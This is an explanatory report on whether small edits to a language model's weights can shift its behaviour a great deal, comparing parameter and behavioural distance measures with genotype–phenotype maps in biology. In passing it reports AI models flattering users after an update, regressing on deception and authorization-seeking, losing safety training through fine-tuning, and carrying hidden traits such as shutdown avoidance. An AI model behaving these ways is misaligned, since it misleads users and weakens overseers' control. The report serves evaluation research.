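# Whether small edits to an AI model can produce large shifts in its behaviour

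## What counts as a small edit, and the comparison with genes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has billions of weights. It takes a piece of text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training sets the weights, and the usual way to change a trained model's behaviour is to change them again. In this report, an *edit* is any change to a trained model's weights, and the *base model* is the model before the edit.

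When a developer tests a model and then changes it slightly, someone has to decide whether the test results still hold. Repeating every test takes time and money, so people may infer from a small change in the weights that the model is much the same. Judging whether that inference is sound requires both mathematics and experiments.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that the company expected to be "fairly subtle". The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Behavioural tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. After release, the model's answers flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions,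 and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The episode illustrates the problem, but it doesn't show how small the edit was, because "subtle" referred to the expected change in behaviour and OpenAI gives no figure for how far the weights moved.

Less visible cases may matter more. Fine-tuning, which is training an existing model further on new examples or rewards, has become routine for ordinary users. It can remove a model's safety training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) say most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of this.

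### Kinds of edit

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The training takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, the adapted layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, $B$ might have 16 columns and $A$ 16 rows. The adapter then has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

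Knowledge editing aims to change only one fact or association, such as who holds a certain office. The editor picks out the weights that seem to store it and computes new values for them directly, without general retraining.

Engineers round a model's weights, which they call quantization, to fit the model onto a smaller machine, and they want its behaviour to stay the same. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which software reduces each weight from 16 bits to, say, four, which can distinguish only 16 values. Each small block of weights (32, for example) shares a scale and an offset that convert the stored values back into approximate weights.

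Researchers also add random noise to weights, mostly to study the model. In one set of experiments in *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a separate random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005. Such noise is a *random edit*. Fine-tuning and knowledge editing produce *directed edits*, because training or some other search finds the change for a purpose. Rounding fits neither category neatly, since it follows a fixed rule but aims at no particular behaviour.

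### Parameter distance

Parameter distance is how far an edit moved the weights. The commonest version treats all the weights together as the coordinates of a point and takes the straight-line length of the move: square each weight's change, add up the squares and take the root. That number depends heavily on how many weights a model has and how large they are, so researchers often divide it by the length of the base weights:

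$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses this relative length to compare base models, layer by layer, with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason.

*RL's Razor* (2025), which compares what different training methods cause a model to forget, includes three other ways to add up the same changes. The L1 length is the sum of the absolute changes. The spectral norm is the most that a change to a matrix can stretch any input. A Fisher-weighted length counts changes more heavily where the outputs are more sensitive to them.

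Instead of length, one can measure the number of weights that changed, or the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix moved. A LoRA caps the rank by design. Without a cap, rank may not distinguish between edits, because every training method in *RL's Razor* produced changes of full rank.

Counting trained numbers can understate the size of an edit made with an adapter, because each entry of $B$ multiplies a whole row of $A$, so training one entry shifts an entire row of the combined matrix. Edits with equal counts can also have very different effects. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, froze $A$ and used reinforcement learning to train just 10,000 entries of $B$ in a model with 1.5 billion weights. When they picked the entries at random, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 9.5% to 9.8%. When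 they picked entries on which the training signal was consistently strong, it reached 64.2%, slightly above the result for the full adapter. The chosen entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones under reinforcement learning, a small difference compared with the gap in accuracy. The effect also depends on the training method. Under supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, random and chosen sets of 50,000 entries ended within half a point of each other.

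The last measure is the amount of training, counted in examples or computing operations. It is only a stand-in for distance, but it is convenient because developers already record it, and some legal thresholds use it. *LLM DNA* (2025), which summarises a model's behaviour as a numerical fingerprint, gives a reason for caution. Full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-weight model on ten maths examples moved its fingerprint by 0.69, while ten thousand examples moved it by 0.80, so a thousandfold increase in data added about a sixth to the distance.

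An edit can be small by one of these measures and large by another, so calling an edit "small" is meaningful only if the measure is named. Gan and Isola's noise, added to a model of seven billion weights, would have a length of about 420 (the standard deviation times the square root of the number of weights). It changes every weight and has full rank, but making it takes no training. An edit that changed only one weight, by 420, would have the same length but a rank of one.

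### Behavioural distance

Behavioural distance is how much a model's outputs change on a given set of inputs. The crudest measure compares test scores before and after the edit. Because answers can change while the score stays the same, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) recommends measuring "flips", the share of answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, also covers disagreement, which includes switches from one wrong answer to another.

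Qamar and colleagues rounded a seven-billion-weight model to four bits and tested it on 1,838 questions about everyday physical situations. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%, a net loss of roughly four questions, but 4.84% of the answers, or about 89, flipped.

A finer measure looks at the probabilities themselves. The standard choice is the *KL divergence*. For a base model that assigns probabilities $P$ to the possible next tokens, and an edited model that assigns $Q$, it is

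$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

with the sum running over every token $v$. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens that the base model favoured. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an edit moves their probabilities from 90 and 10% to 50 and 50. The divergence is then 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Swap the roles of the two models and it comes to 0.51, so a report of KL divergence should state the direction. It should also state the inputs over which the researcher averaged.

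KL divergence can become enormous when the edited model gives almost no probability to a token the base model allowed, so some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and has a fixed maximum. The total variation distance is also bounded, and measures the fraction of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It was 56% in Qamar and colleagues' example, but that figure covers the whole vocabulary for the next token after the prompt, and much of the movement may not affect which answer the model ranks first.

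*TMS* (2026) proves that if a score runs from 0 to 1, an edit cannot change its expected value by more than the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over the test inputs. An average KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 20 percentage points. This bound is loose, and it requires measuring the model's behaviour on those same inputs rather than measuring its weights.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared 28 rounded versions of one model. Among the 17 closest to the original, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of flipped answers and 0.00 with the overall test score. A larger divergence meant that more answers had changed, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

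Safety questions often call for something more specific, namely the rate of a given behaviour before and after the edit. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) writes the rate of an undesirable behaviour $b$ in the base model $M$ as $r_b(M)$ and in the fine-tuned model $M'$ as $r_b(M')$, and scales the change by the room left for it to grow:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

A rise from 2% to 51% gives 0.5, because 51% is halfway from the starting rate to the worst possible rate. Separate rates matter because a model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had become less lazy but had regressed on deception and on asking for authorization, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

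All of these figures depend on the inputs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained several models on maths problems alone, then measured how far their predictions had moved on maths and on seven other kinds of task. For an eight-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.0346 nats on maths and 0.0023 on the other tasks, so the same edit produced a shift fifteen times as large on maths.

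The choice of inputs can even change which of two edits looks smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning in one run, and in another trained it to match a larger model's probabilities. On maths, reinforcement learning moved the model's predictions over five times as far as matching the larger model did (0.0246 against 0.0045). On the other tasks, matching the larger model moved them six times as far as reinforcement learning did (0.0155 against 0.0025). Accuracy on those other tasks fell by 1.1 points after the model was trained to match the larger one, and rose by 1.0 after reinforcement learning.

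Testing more inputs of the same sort does not solve this problem. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the distance between two networks to within a few per cent, but only for the kind of data from which the examples come. Even a very precise measurement can therefore miss a behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) studies five models, each with a trait such as sycophancy or avoidance of shutdown that appears only in narrow scenarios. When the researchers fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, each model began to show its trait broadly, and did so faster than a control model without the trait. Each model had therefore differed from its control before the fine-tuning, in a way that tests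 on ordinary inputs could easily miss.

### What "a good proxy" can mean

People who call parameter distance a good proxy for behavioural distance may be making any of three claims:

- Larger edits tend to change behaviour more.
- A small edit guarantees a small change in behaviour.
- A large edit implies a large change in behaviour.

Three claims about the size of an edit are easy to confuse, but they support different decisions. A team with twenty edited models and time to test five can choose which to test knowing only that smaller edits usually change behaviour less. A developer who skips the tests because the weights hardly moved is assuming that a small edit never changes behaviour much. A rule that treats any heavily modified model as a new one depends on a third claim, that large edits bring large changes.

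The two claims also require different evidence, since a tendency allows exceptions and has to be judged over many edits, while one clear counterexample disproves a guarantee. The guarantee is trivially true in one sense, because a language model's probabilities vary continuously with its weights, so a small enough edit must have a small effect on them. The practical question is whether the edits people actually make are small enough. Even if they are, a tiny shift in probability can change which of two nearly tied answers is more likely.

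Benjamin and colleagues studied this question in small image-recognition networks in 2018 and found mixed results. Over a whole training run, networks whose weights had moved further from their starting values had also changed more in their outputs. But from one pass through the data to the next, the change in weights and the change in outputs were negatively correlated for most of training. They also started three networks from different random weights. The three sets of weights were far apart, yet the untrained networks computed almost the same function, which is evidence against the idea that a large difference in weights implies a large difference in behaviour. Networks of that size are a weak guide to today's language models, but the mixed results are a reason to test the three claims separately.

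### Genotype and phenotype

Biologists have long asked a version of the same question about genes. An organism's *genotype* is its genetic sequence, and its *phenotype* is the form or function that results. The rule that links each genotype to its phenotype is called the genotype–phenotype map. A *mutation* changes the genotype, in the simplest case by replacing one letter of the sequence. Nobody can write down the map for whole organisms, but for simple systems, such as short strands of RNA that fold into shapes, researchers can compute it for every possible sequence and see what each mutation does.

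*From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work. In the maps it describes, many genotypes typically share one phenotype, and the number of genotypes per phenotype often varies by many orders of magnitude. In some maps, the phenotype also depends on surroundings such as temperature, much as a model's behaviour depends on its inputs.

| In biology | In a model |
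|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights |
| Phenotype | Behaviour on stated inputs |
| Environment | The inputs |
| Mutation | Edit |
| Neutral mutation: the phenotype stays as it was | An edit that leaves behaviour as it was |
| Large-effect mutation: a small genetic change with a large effect | A small edit that changes behaviour a great deal |
| Phenotypic bias: random variation produces some phenotypes far more often than others | Some behaviours are easier to reach than others |

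Genes are made of discrete letters, so changing one letter is a natural smallest step. Model weights vary almost continuously, so they have no equivalent. Mutations also occur regardless of whether they would benefit the organism, while most edits to a model come from a process that searches for a particular change in behaviour.

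## Mutations: many change little, a few change a great deal

RNA folding is the genotype–phenotype map that biologists know best. An RNA molecule is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and U. C pairs with G, A pairs with U, and G pairs more weakly with U, so the chain folds back on itself. Paired stretches form stems and unpaired stretches form loops. The molecule's secondary structure, or shape for short, is the list of which letters pair with which. The sequence of letters is the genotype and the shape is the phenotype. The shape helps determine what the molecule does in a cell.

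In *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015) used software to work out the most stable shape of every possible sequence for short chains. Of the about 16.8 million chains of 12 letters, 85% do not fold, and the rest share 57 shapes. At 20 letters, about 1.1 trillion sequences produce 11,218 folded shapes.

### How often a mutation keeps the shape

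All the sequences that fold into a shape $p$ make up its *neutral set*. The *frequency* of the shape, $f_p$, is the share of all possible sequences that belong to this set, which is also the chance that a random sequence folds into $p$. The *mutational robustness* of the shape, $\rho_p$, is the average share of single-letter changes that leave it as it was. A chain of $L$ letters has $3L$ possible single changes, since each letter can turn into any of three others, so

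$$\rho_p = \frac{1}{F_p}\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{3L}$$

where $F_p$ is the number of sequences in the neutral set, the sum runs over those sequences, and $n_g$ is the number of single changes to sequence $g$ that keep the shape.

Greenbury and colleagues needed a baseline to judge whether a given robustness is high, so they assigned shapes to sequences at random, keeping the number of sequences for each shape the same. In this random map, mutating a sequence is like drawing a new one from the whole pool. The chance that the new sequence has shape $p$ is $f_p$, the fraction of all sequences with that shape, so the robustness of shape $p$ is $\rho_p = f_p$.

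Real maps lie far above that line. In RNA and in two simplified models of proteins, Greenbury and colleagues found that robustness grows roughly with the logarithm of frequency, and that for rare shapes it exceeds the random value by several orders of magnitude. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, give the approximate relation for RNA as

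$$\rho_p \approx 1 + \frac{\log_4 f_p}{L}$$

They also proved that no arrangement of sequences can exceed this level. Many connected groups of RNA sequences reach exactly the maximum for their size. A shape whose sequences form several separate groups falls somewhat below it.

For a chain of 12 letters and a shape that one sequence in 4,096 produces, the formula gives a maximum robustness of 1 − 6/12, or 0.5, because the logarithm of 1/4,096 to base 4 is −6. At best, 18 of the 36 possible single mutations keep the shape. In a random map, the robustness would be 0.00024, or about one shape-preserving mutation per hundred sequences. A shape 16 times as common has a maximum robustness of 0.67, so a large increase in frequency brings only a modest increase in robustness.

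The logarithm has a simple explanation, which Greenbury and Ahnert (2015) give in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*. If a shape depends on six of the twelve letters and the other six can be anything, 4,096 sequences produce it, or one in every 4,096, and half of all mutations change a free letter and leave the shape alone. If the shape depended on one more letter, it would be four times as rare, but its robustness would fall only from 6/12 to 5/12. Greenbury and Ahnert built a toy map on this principle, using strings of 16 binary digits as genotypes. The digits up to the first "11" determine the phenotype, and the rest are free to vary. The toy map has the same logarithmic relation as RNA. Real RNA isn't divided so cleanly, but mutations in its loops are much more likely to leave the shape alone than mutations in its stems.

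Longer chains cannot be enumerated completely, so Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, sampled them. At 55 letters there are trillions of possible shapes, and a mutant keeps its parent's shape about $10^{12}$ times more often than expected by chance. Because the chance rate is only about one in ten trillion, this ratio is compatible with most mutations changing the shape. The robust finding in RNA is that a large minority or more of mutations leave the shape unchanged, while almost none would in a random map.

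Dingle and colleagues also calculated the robustness of natural RNA sequences from a database. The values closely matched those of random sequences of the same length. Random sequences tend to have common shapes, which are robust, so the match can be explained without supposing that natural selection favoured robust shapes. The comparison relies on the same folding software for both groups, and nobody made the mutants in a laboratory.

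### Neutral networks and long distances

Robustness of this size answers an old objection to evolution by mutation. The biologist Frank Salisbury argued that mutation had almost no chance of finding useful proteins, because there are vastly more possible protein sequences than proteins that have ever existed. In 1970 John Maynard Smith replied that a sequence one mutation away from a working protein is more likely to work than one picked at random. Working sequences might therefore form connected networks, along which a population could move one mutation at a time without passing through a broken form.

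Biologists call such a set of sequences, which share a phenotype and are linked by single mutations, a *neutral network*. The resemblance to "neural network" is a coincidence. Large networks should form once each sequence has, on average, at least one neighbour with the same phenotype. For RNA, this requires a robustness above $1/(3L)$, or about 0.6% at 55 letters. Most real shapes are well above this threshold, whereas in a random map nearly every shape would fall below it and its sequences would be scattered and isolated.

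Physical constraints still split some neutral sets into separate networks. A G–C pair in a stem can become A–U in two harmless steps, because G–U also pairs. But a C–G pair cannot become G–C one letter at a time without breaking the pairing. Greenbury and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, the neutral set of a shape with $n$ stem pairs splits into about $2^n$ networks, often of similar size.

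Sequences in the same network can differ greatly. In the example with six free letters, two chains can differ at half their positions and still have the same shape. Simulated proteins can differ even more. In *Thermodynamic Prediction of Protein Neutrality*, Bloom, Silberg and colleagues (2004) evolved model proteins of 20 units on a grid that had to fold in a given way. The sequences evolved for one fold shared on average only 15% of their units, while those for another shared 41%. According to Manrubia and colleagues, experiments have confirmed, four decades after Maynard Smith's proposal, that neutral networks exist in real molecules and give access to new phenotypes.

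A large genetic distance is therefore weak evidence of a different phenotype, but large random changes can still change the phenotype. Greenbury and colleagues made several random mutations at once and measured how often the original phenotype survived. The survival rate had dropped below the random map's by the seventh mutation for 12-letter RNA, and by the fifth and sixth for the two protein models.

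The two results fit together because a population drifting along a neutral network loses, at every step, the mutants that break the phenotype, so only harmless changes accumulate. Seven changes filtered this way can leave a shape intact, even though seven unfiltered changes usually destroy it. The number of changes alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the shape will survive.

### What mutations do to real proteins

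A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and its gene specifies their order. Laboratories can now make and test nearly every possible replacement of one amino acid in a protein. Bloom and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with such replacements. In one, 84% of them left T4 lysozyme, an enzyme from a virus that attacks bacteria, still working. In the other, 65% left the lac repressor, a bacterial protein that switches genes off, still working.

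The most complete data are on Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and that yeast need to survive. Flynn, Rossouw and colleagues engineered yeast with 14,160 variants of Hsp90, covering nearly every possible change to a single one of its 709 amino acids (*Comprehensive fitness maps of Hsp90 show widespread environmental dependence*, 2020). They grew the variants together in one flask and used DNA sequencing to track which became more or less common. To make defects easier to see, they had the cells produce barely as much Hsp90 as they needed.

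Most variants grew about as well as normal yeast. Hsp90 still worked with every possible replacement at 425 positions, or 60% of the protein. At 17 positions, or about 2%, at least 15 of the possible replacements were as damaging as having no working Hsp90. Every mutation replaced a single amino acid, so size can't explain why their effects differed. All but one of the 17 sensitive positions either touch ATP, the molecule that supplies the protein's energy, or take part in the movements that ATP drives. Across the whole protein, distance from ATP accounted for about half of the variation in how sensitive positions were to mutation.

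A mutation's effect also depends on the environment. Heat and diamide, a chemical that damages proteins, made many defects worse, while salt and ethanol tended to relieve them. A mutation that looks neutral in a warm, nutrient-rich flask may therefore be harmful elsewhere. That may be one reason Hsp90 has evolved less than the laboratory results suggest. Another is that natural selection, acting on large populations over many generations, can remove defects far too small to detect in growth experiments.

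Experiments like these often find two peaks in the distribution of effects. Many mutations do almost nothing, many others are about as harmful as losing the gene, and relatively few fall in between. *Latent Effects of Hsp90 Mutants Revealed at Reduced Expression Levels* (Jiang, Mishra and colleagues, 2013) reports this pattern among all possible replacements at nine neighbouring positions in Hsp90. The same laboratory had earlier reported two peaks for a region of the protein.

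Data on whole genomes are patchier, because researchers cannot make every mutation in an organism and must often infer effects from DNA differences within and between species. Adam Eyre-Walker and Peter Keightley reviewed that evidence in 2007 and concluded that beneficial mutations are rare and that the distribution of harmful effects has several peaks. The proportions of beneficial, neutral and harmful mutations vary between species, and between DNA that codes for proteins and DNA that does not.

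The proportions also depend on the starting point. Papkou and colleagues, in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, tested more than 260,000 versions of a bacterial gene, covering all combinations of the nine letters that specify three adjacent amino acids. Most versions had low fitness. This is consistent with the Hsp90 results, because most of these versions differ from the natural gene at several of the nine letters, whereas Flynn and colleagues changed one amino acid at a time in a protein that already worked. As Maynard Smith argued, sequences close to a working one are unusually likely to work too.

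### How small losses add up to a sudden failure

A protein has to fold to work, and it stays folded because the folded state has lower free energy than the unfolded one. The difference, $\Delta G$, is negative for a stable protein, typically between −5 and −15 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). The share of molecules that are folded at any moment follows from statistical physics, as *The Site-Specific Amino Acid Preferences of Homologous Proteins Depend on Sequence Divergence* sets out:

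$$P_{\text{folded}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta G / kT}}$$

Here $kT$ is the energy scale of random thermal motion, about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. Mutations usually make a protein less stable. In a collection of more than 2,000 measurements that Bloom and colleagues cite, the average replacement reduced stability by 0.9 kcal/mol. Suppose a protein starts at −5 kcal/mol and each mutation adds exactly 1 kcal/mol.

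| Mutations | $\Delta G$ (kcal/mol) | Share of molecules folded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 99.98% |
| 1 | −4 | 99.9% |
| 2 | −3 | 99.4% |
| 3 | −2 | 96.7% |
| 4 | −1 | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | +1 | 16% |

All six mutations change the sequence by the same amount and reduce stability by the same amount. But the first lowers the share of protein that is folded by 0.1 percentage points, and the sixth lowers it by 34. An experimenter who tested the protein after each of the first three mutations would have found almost nothing wrong and might have expected the rest to be harmless too.

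Bloom and colleagues used this mechanism to predict what share of proteins would still work after any given number of random mutations. They assumed that a protein works as long as its stability stays above some minimum, and that the effects of separate mutations on stability add up. The calculation also requires the distribution of these effects for single mutations. The theory predicts that the working share eventually falls by a constant factor with each further mutation. For a protein that starts with extra stability, the share should fall more slowly at first, then at the same rate as for other proteins.

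To test the prediction, the researchers used TEM1 β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from the antibiotic ampicillin. They compared the normal enzyme with a variant that differs by one amino acid and is 2.7 kcal/mol more stable. They copied the genes for both versions with a deliberately error-prone method, put the copies into bacteria, and counted how many bacteria survived ampicillin. The figures below show survival relative to bacteria with unmutated genes.

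| Average mutations per gene | Normal enzyme | More stable variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 78% | 92% |
| 3.9 | 37% | 61% |
| 6.5 | 17% | 27% |

The results agreed well with the theory, although Bloom and colleagues had to fit the amount of spare stability to the data because they could not measure it directly. The theory also leaves out mutations that damage a protein's working parts without unfolding it, so for proteins with many such parts it gives only an upper limit.

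Both unmutated enzymes protected their hosts, so a test of ampicillin resistance alone would not have revealed that one could tolerate more damage from mutations. A mutation can thus be neutral when it occurs and still change the effect of the next one. Genotypes that tolerate mutations may also tolerate other disturbances. In a computer model, *Global geometry of the genotype-phenotype map illuminates a trade-off* (2026) found that genotypes whose main phenotype persisted under random noise in gene expression also tended to withstand mutations better.

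Human cells show signs of the same threshold. Inherited faults in MSH2, a protein that helps repair DNA, can cause Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of several cancers. *Predicting the impact of Lynch syndrome-causing missense mutations from structural calculations* compared the calculated loss of stability from mutations in MSH2 with the amount of the protein in cells. Levels generally dropped once the calculated loss exceeded about 3 kcal/mol. The data were widely scattered, so the calculation for a single mutation is only a rough guide to its effect.

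Like spare stability, having more of a protein than the cell needs can buffer the effects of mutations. Jiang and colleagues found that yeast could lose more than nine-tenths of its Hsp90 with little effect on growth. At normal levels of the protein, a mutation would have to remove 79% of each molecule's function to slow growth by 5%. Reducing the supply of Hsp90 revealed that most of the seemingly harmless mutations at their nine positions had removed between 10% and 90% of the protein's function. This damage had one broad peak, which became two sharp peaks in the growth measurements because of the way growth depends on Hsp90.

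That result weakens the case for stability as a complete explanation, at least in this part of the protein, which probably binds to other molecules. It also casts doubt on some of the higher estimates of neutrality, since whether a mutation counts as neutral always depends on the test used. Jiang and colleagues note that the function of T4 lysozyme has to fall about thirtyfold before the virus grows measurably worse, so some of the 84% of replacements that passed as functional may have done considerable damage.

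### Sudden switches in RNA and in people

Thresholds produce an abrupt loss of function, but a small mutation can also switch a molecule from one well-formed shape to another. Suppose an RNA sequence can fold into two quite different shapes, one more stable than the other by 1 kcal/mol. At body temperature, about 84% of the molecules will be in the more stable shape and 16% in the other. If a single mutation weakens the favoured shape by 2 kcal/mol, which the loss of one base pair can easily do, the percentages swap, and most molecules take on a shape that lacks many of the original base pairs.

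Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster studied such changes in 1998. They called a change from one RNA shape to another continuous if mutations can easily produce it from the sequences that have the old shape, as when a stem loses a pair at its end. In a *discontinuous transition*, such as a whole stem sliding along or pairing up with a new partner, only a few of those sequences can make the change. In their simulations of evolving RNA, sudden improvements mostly coincided with discontinuous transitions. Neutral drift, a long run of mutations with no visible effect, helped bring about these jumps by carrying populations to the rare sequences from which one more mutation could cause them.

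How sharp such a switch looks depends on how one describes the phenotype. Most computed maps record only the most stable shape, so they would show a complete change in the example above. Sappington and Mohanty (2023), in *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness*, instead gave each sequence a probability for every shape. Measured this way, robustness was lower than in the usual maps and fell further as the temperature rose. Common shapes were still much more robust than expected by chance, but the rarest were barely more so. Some of the robustness in the usual maps therefore comes from ignoring every shape but the most stable.

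Sickle cell disease is the standard example of a small mutation with a large effect on a whole organism. A change to one letter in the gene for beta-globin, which is part of the oxygen carrier haemoglobin, replaces one amino acid with another. The protein still folds, but has a sticky patch on its surface. When oxygen is low, haemoglobin molecules join into long fibres that bend red blood cells into stiff crescents. These cells block small vessels and break down early. Greenbury and colleagues mention the disease as a case of assembly without limit, in which a building block that should form a small, closed cluster keeps adding copies of itself.

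Most single amino-acid replacements in a protein don't have as large an effect as the sickle-cell mutation. It has this effect because it changes how haemoglobin molecules fit together, and each red blood cell contains hundreds of millions of them. The effect also depends on the person's other copy of the gene. People who inherit the mutation from both parents have sickle-cell disease, while those who inherit it from one parent are usually well and have some protection against malaria.

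### Genetic distance as a predictor

Biologists can use the number of mutations to predict average effects. When mutations are random and selection doesn't filter them, more mutations do more damage, and the TEM1 experiment shows that a simple theory can predict how fast the damage grows. The number is of little use for predicting the effect of an individual mutation, which may do nothing or cause sickle cell disease. Biologists can predict that effect better if they know which position changed, how much stability the protein had to spare and what conditions the organism lives in. Sequences that have diverged under natural selection may differ at many positions only because they have spent a long time drifting along a neutral network.

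Much of the theory rests on computed maps, which are simplifications. Even for RNA, a folding method of the kind these studies use correctly predicted only about 73% of the base pairs in a set of known structures. Researchers have enumerated complete maps only for very short chains. Other systems do not always resemble RNA. Manrubia and colleagues report that in some versions of a standard protein-folding model, nearly all sequences are useless and the neutral networks are tiny and mostly disconnected. In models of gene regulation and metabolism, most genotypes are also useless, but large neutral networks run through the space of possible genotypes.

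Organisms add further layers. A mutation alters a protein, the protein affects chemical reactions and the activity of other genes, and these together shape the body. Each layer can hide a change, as surplus Hsp90 does in yeast, or enlarge it, as the fibres do in sickle cell disease. Adding a layer to a model can even reverse its conclusion. The disconnected networks of the protein-folding model would severely hinder evolution on their own, but they no longer do so once a model also includes how proteins interact. Manrubia and colleagues consider it an open question whether maps of this kind can predict the phenotypes of whole organisms.

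## Why some directions in weight space matter far more than others

Some changes to a neural network's weights have no effect on its outputs, like neutral mutations in genetics, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Other changes alter the outputs too little to matter. Whether a change is harmless depends on its direction, meaning which weights go up, which go down and in what proportion. An edit in one direction can have millions of times the effect of an edit of the same size in another.

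### Different weights, identical outputs

Reordering hidden units is the simplest example of a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same. Hidden units are the intermediate values that a network computes, layer by layer, between its input and its output. Each unit has incoming weights, which determine its value, and outgoing weights, which carry that value to the next layer. If two units in a layer swap places along with all their weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the output doesn't change. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ possible orderings, all of which produce the same output.

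The reordered weights can be far from the originals. If the units' weights are unrelated to one another and average about zero, a random reordering moves the layer's weight vector by about 1.4 times its length. Replacing the weights with random numbers of the same size would move the vector just as far but destroy what the layer had learned.

Rescaling gives a continuous range of equivalent weights. Many networks pass their hidden values through a rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this property to build equivalent networks by multiplying a layer's incoming weights by any positive number $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, which leaves every output unchanged.

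Language models are transformers, which use attention heads to carry information from one token to another. In each head, a value matrix extracts information and an output matrix adds it to the model's running state. Only the product of the two matters, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse doesn't change the result. In the basic design, the query and key matrices, which set how strongly each token draws on the others, can be changed in the same way. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue many such symmetries, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes those of attention heads in models with billions of weights.

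Only continuous symmetries matter for small edits, because reordering heads or units leads to a separate, distant set of weights that computes the same function. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) explains that continuous symmetries create directions in which the weights can start to move with no effect. A typical model with seven billion weights might have 32 layers of 32 heads, each 128 units wide. Changes to a head's value matrix can be offset exactly by changes to its output matrix, which gives 128 × 128 flat directions per head, or about 16.8 million across the model. These are only about a quarter of 1% of all directions in weight space, so if most small edits are harmless, these exact offsets are not the main reason.

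### A network with two weights

In the function $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$, with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the product of the weights is 1, so the output equals the input. Changing $a$ to 20 and $b$ to 0.05 moves the weights by about 10 but leaves the output unchanged, because the product is still 1. Changing $b$ alone to 0.2 moves the weights by only 0.1 but doubles the output.

The harmless edit is a hundred times as long as the one that doubles the output. Dividing by the length of the base weights leaves this ratio unchanged, because both edits start from the same weights. The harmless edit's relative distance is about 100%, and the other's is about 1%. Even in this tiny network, the size of an edit alone does not determine how much the behaviour changes.

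### A formula for small edits

For a model that outputs probabilities, the effect of a very small edit follows a general rule. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the weights, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F \delta$$

The matrix $F$ is the *Fisher information*, which records how strongly the outputs respond to tiny changes in the weights:

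$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(v \mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(v \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

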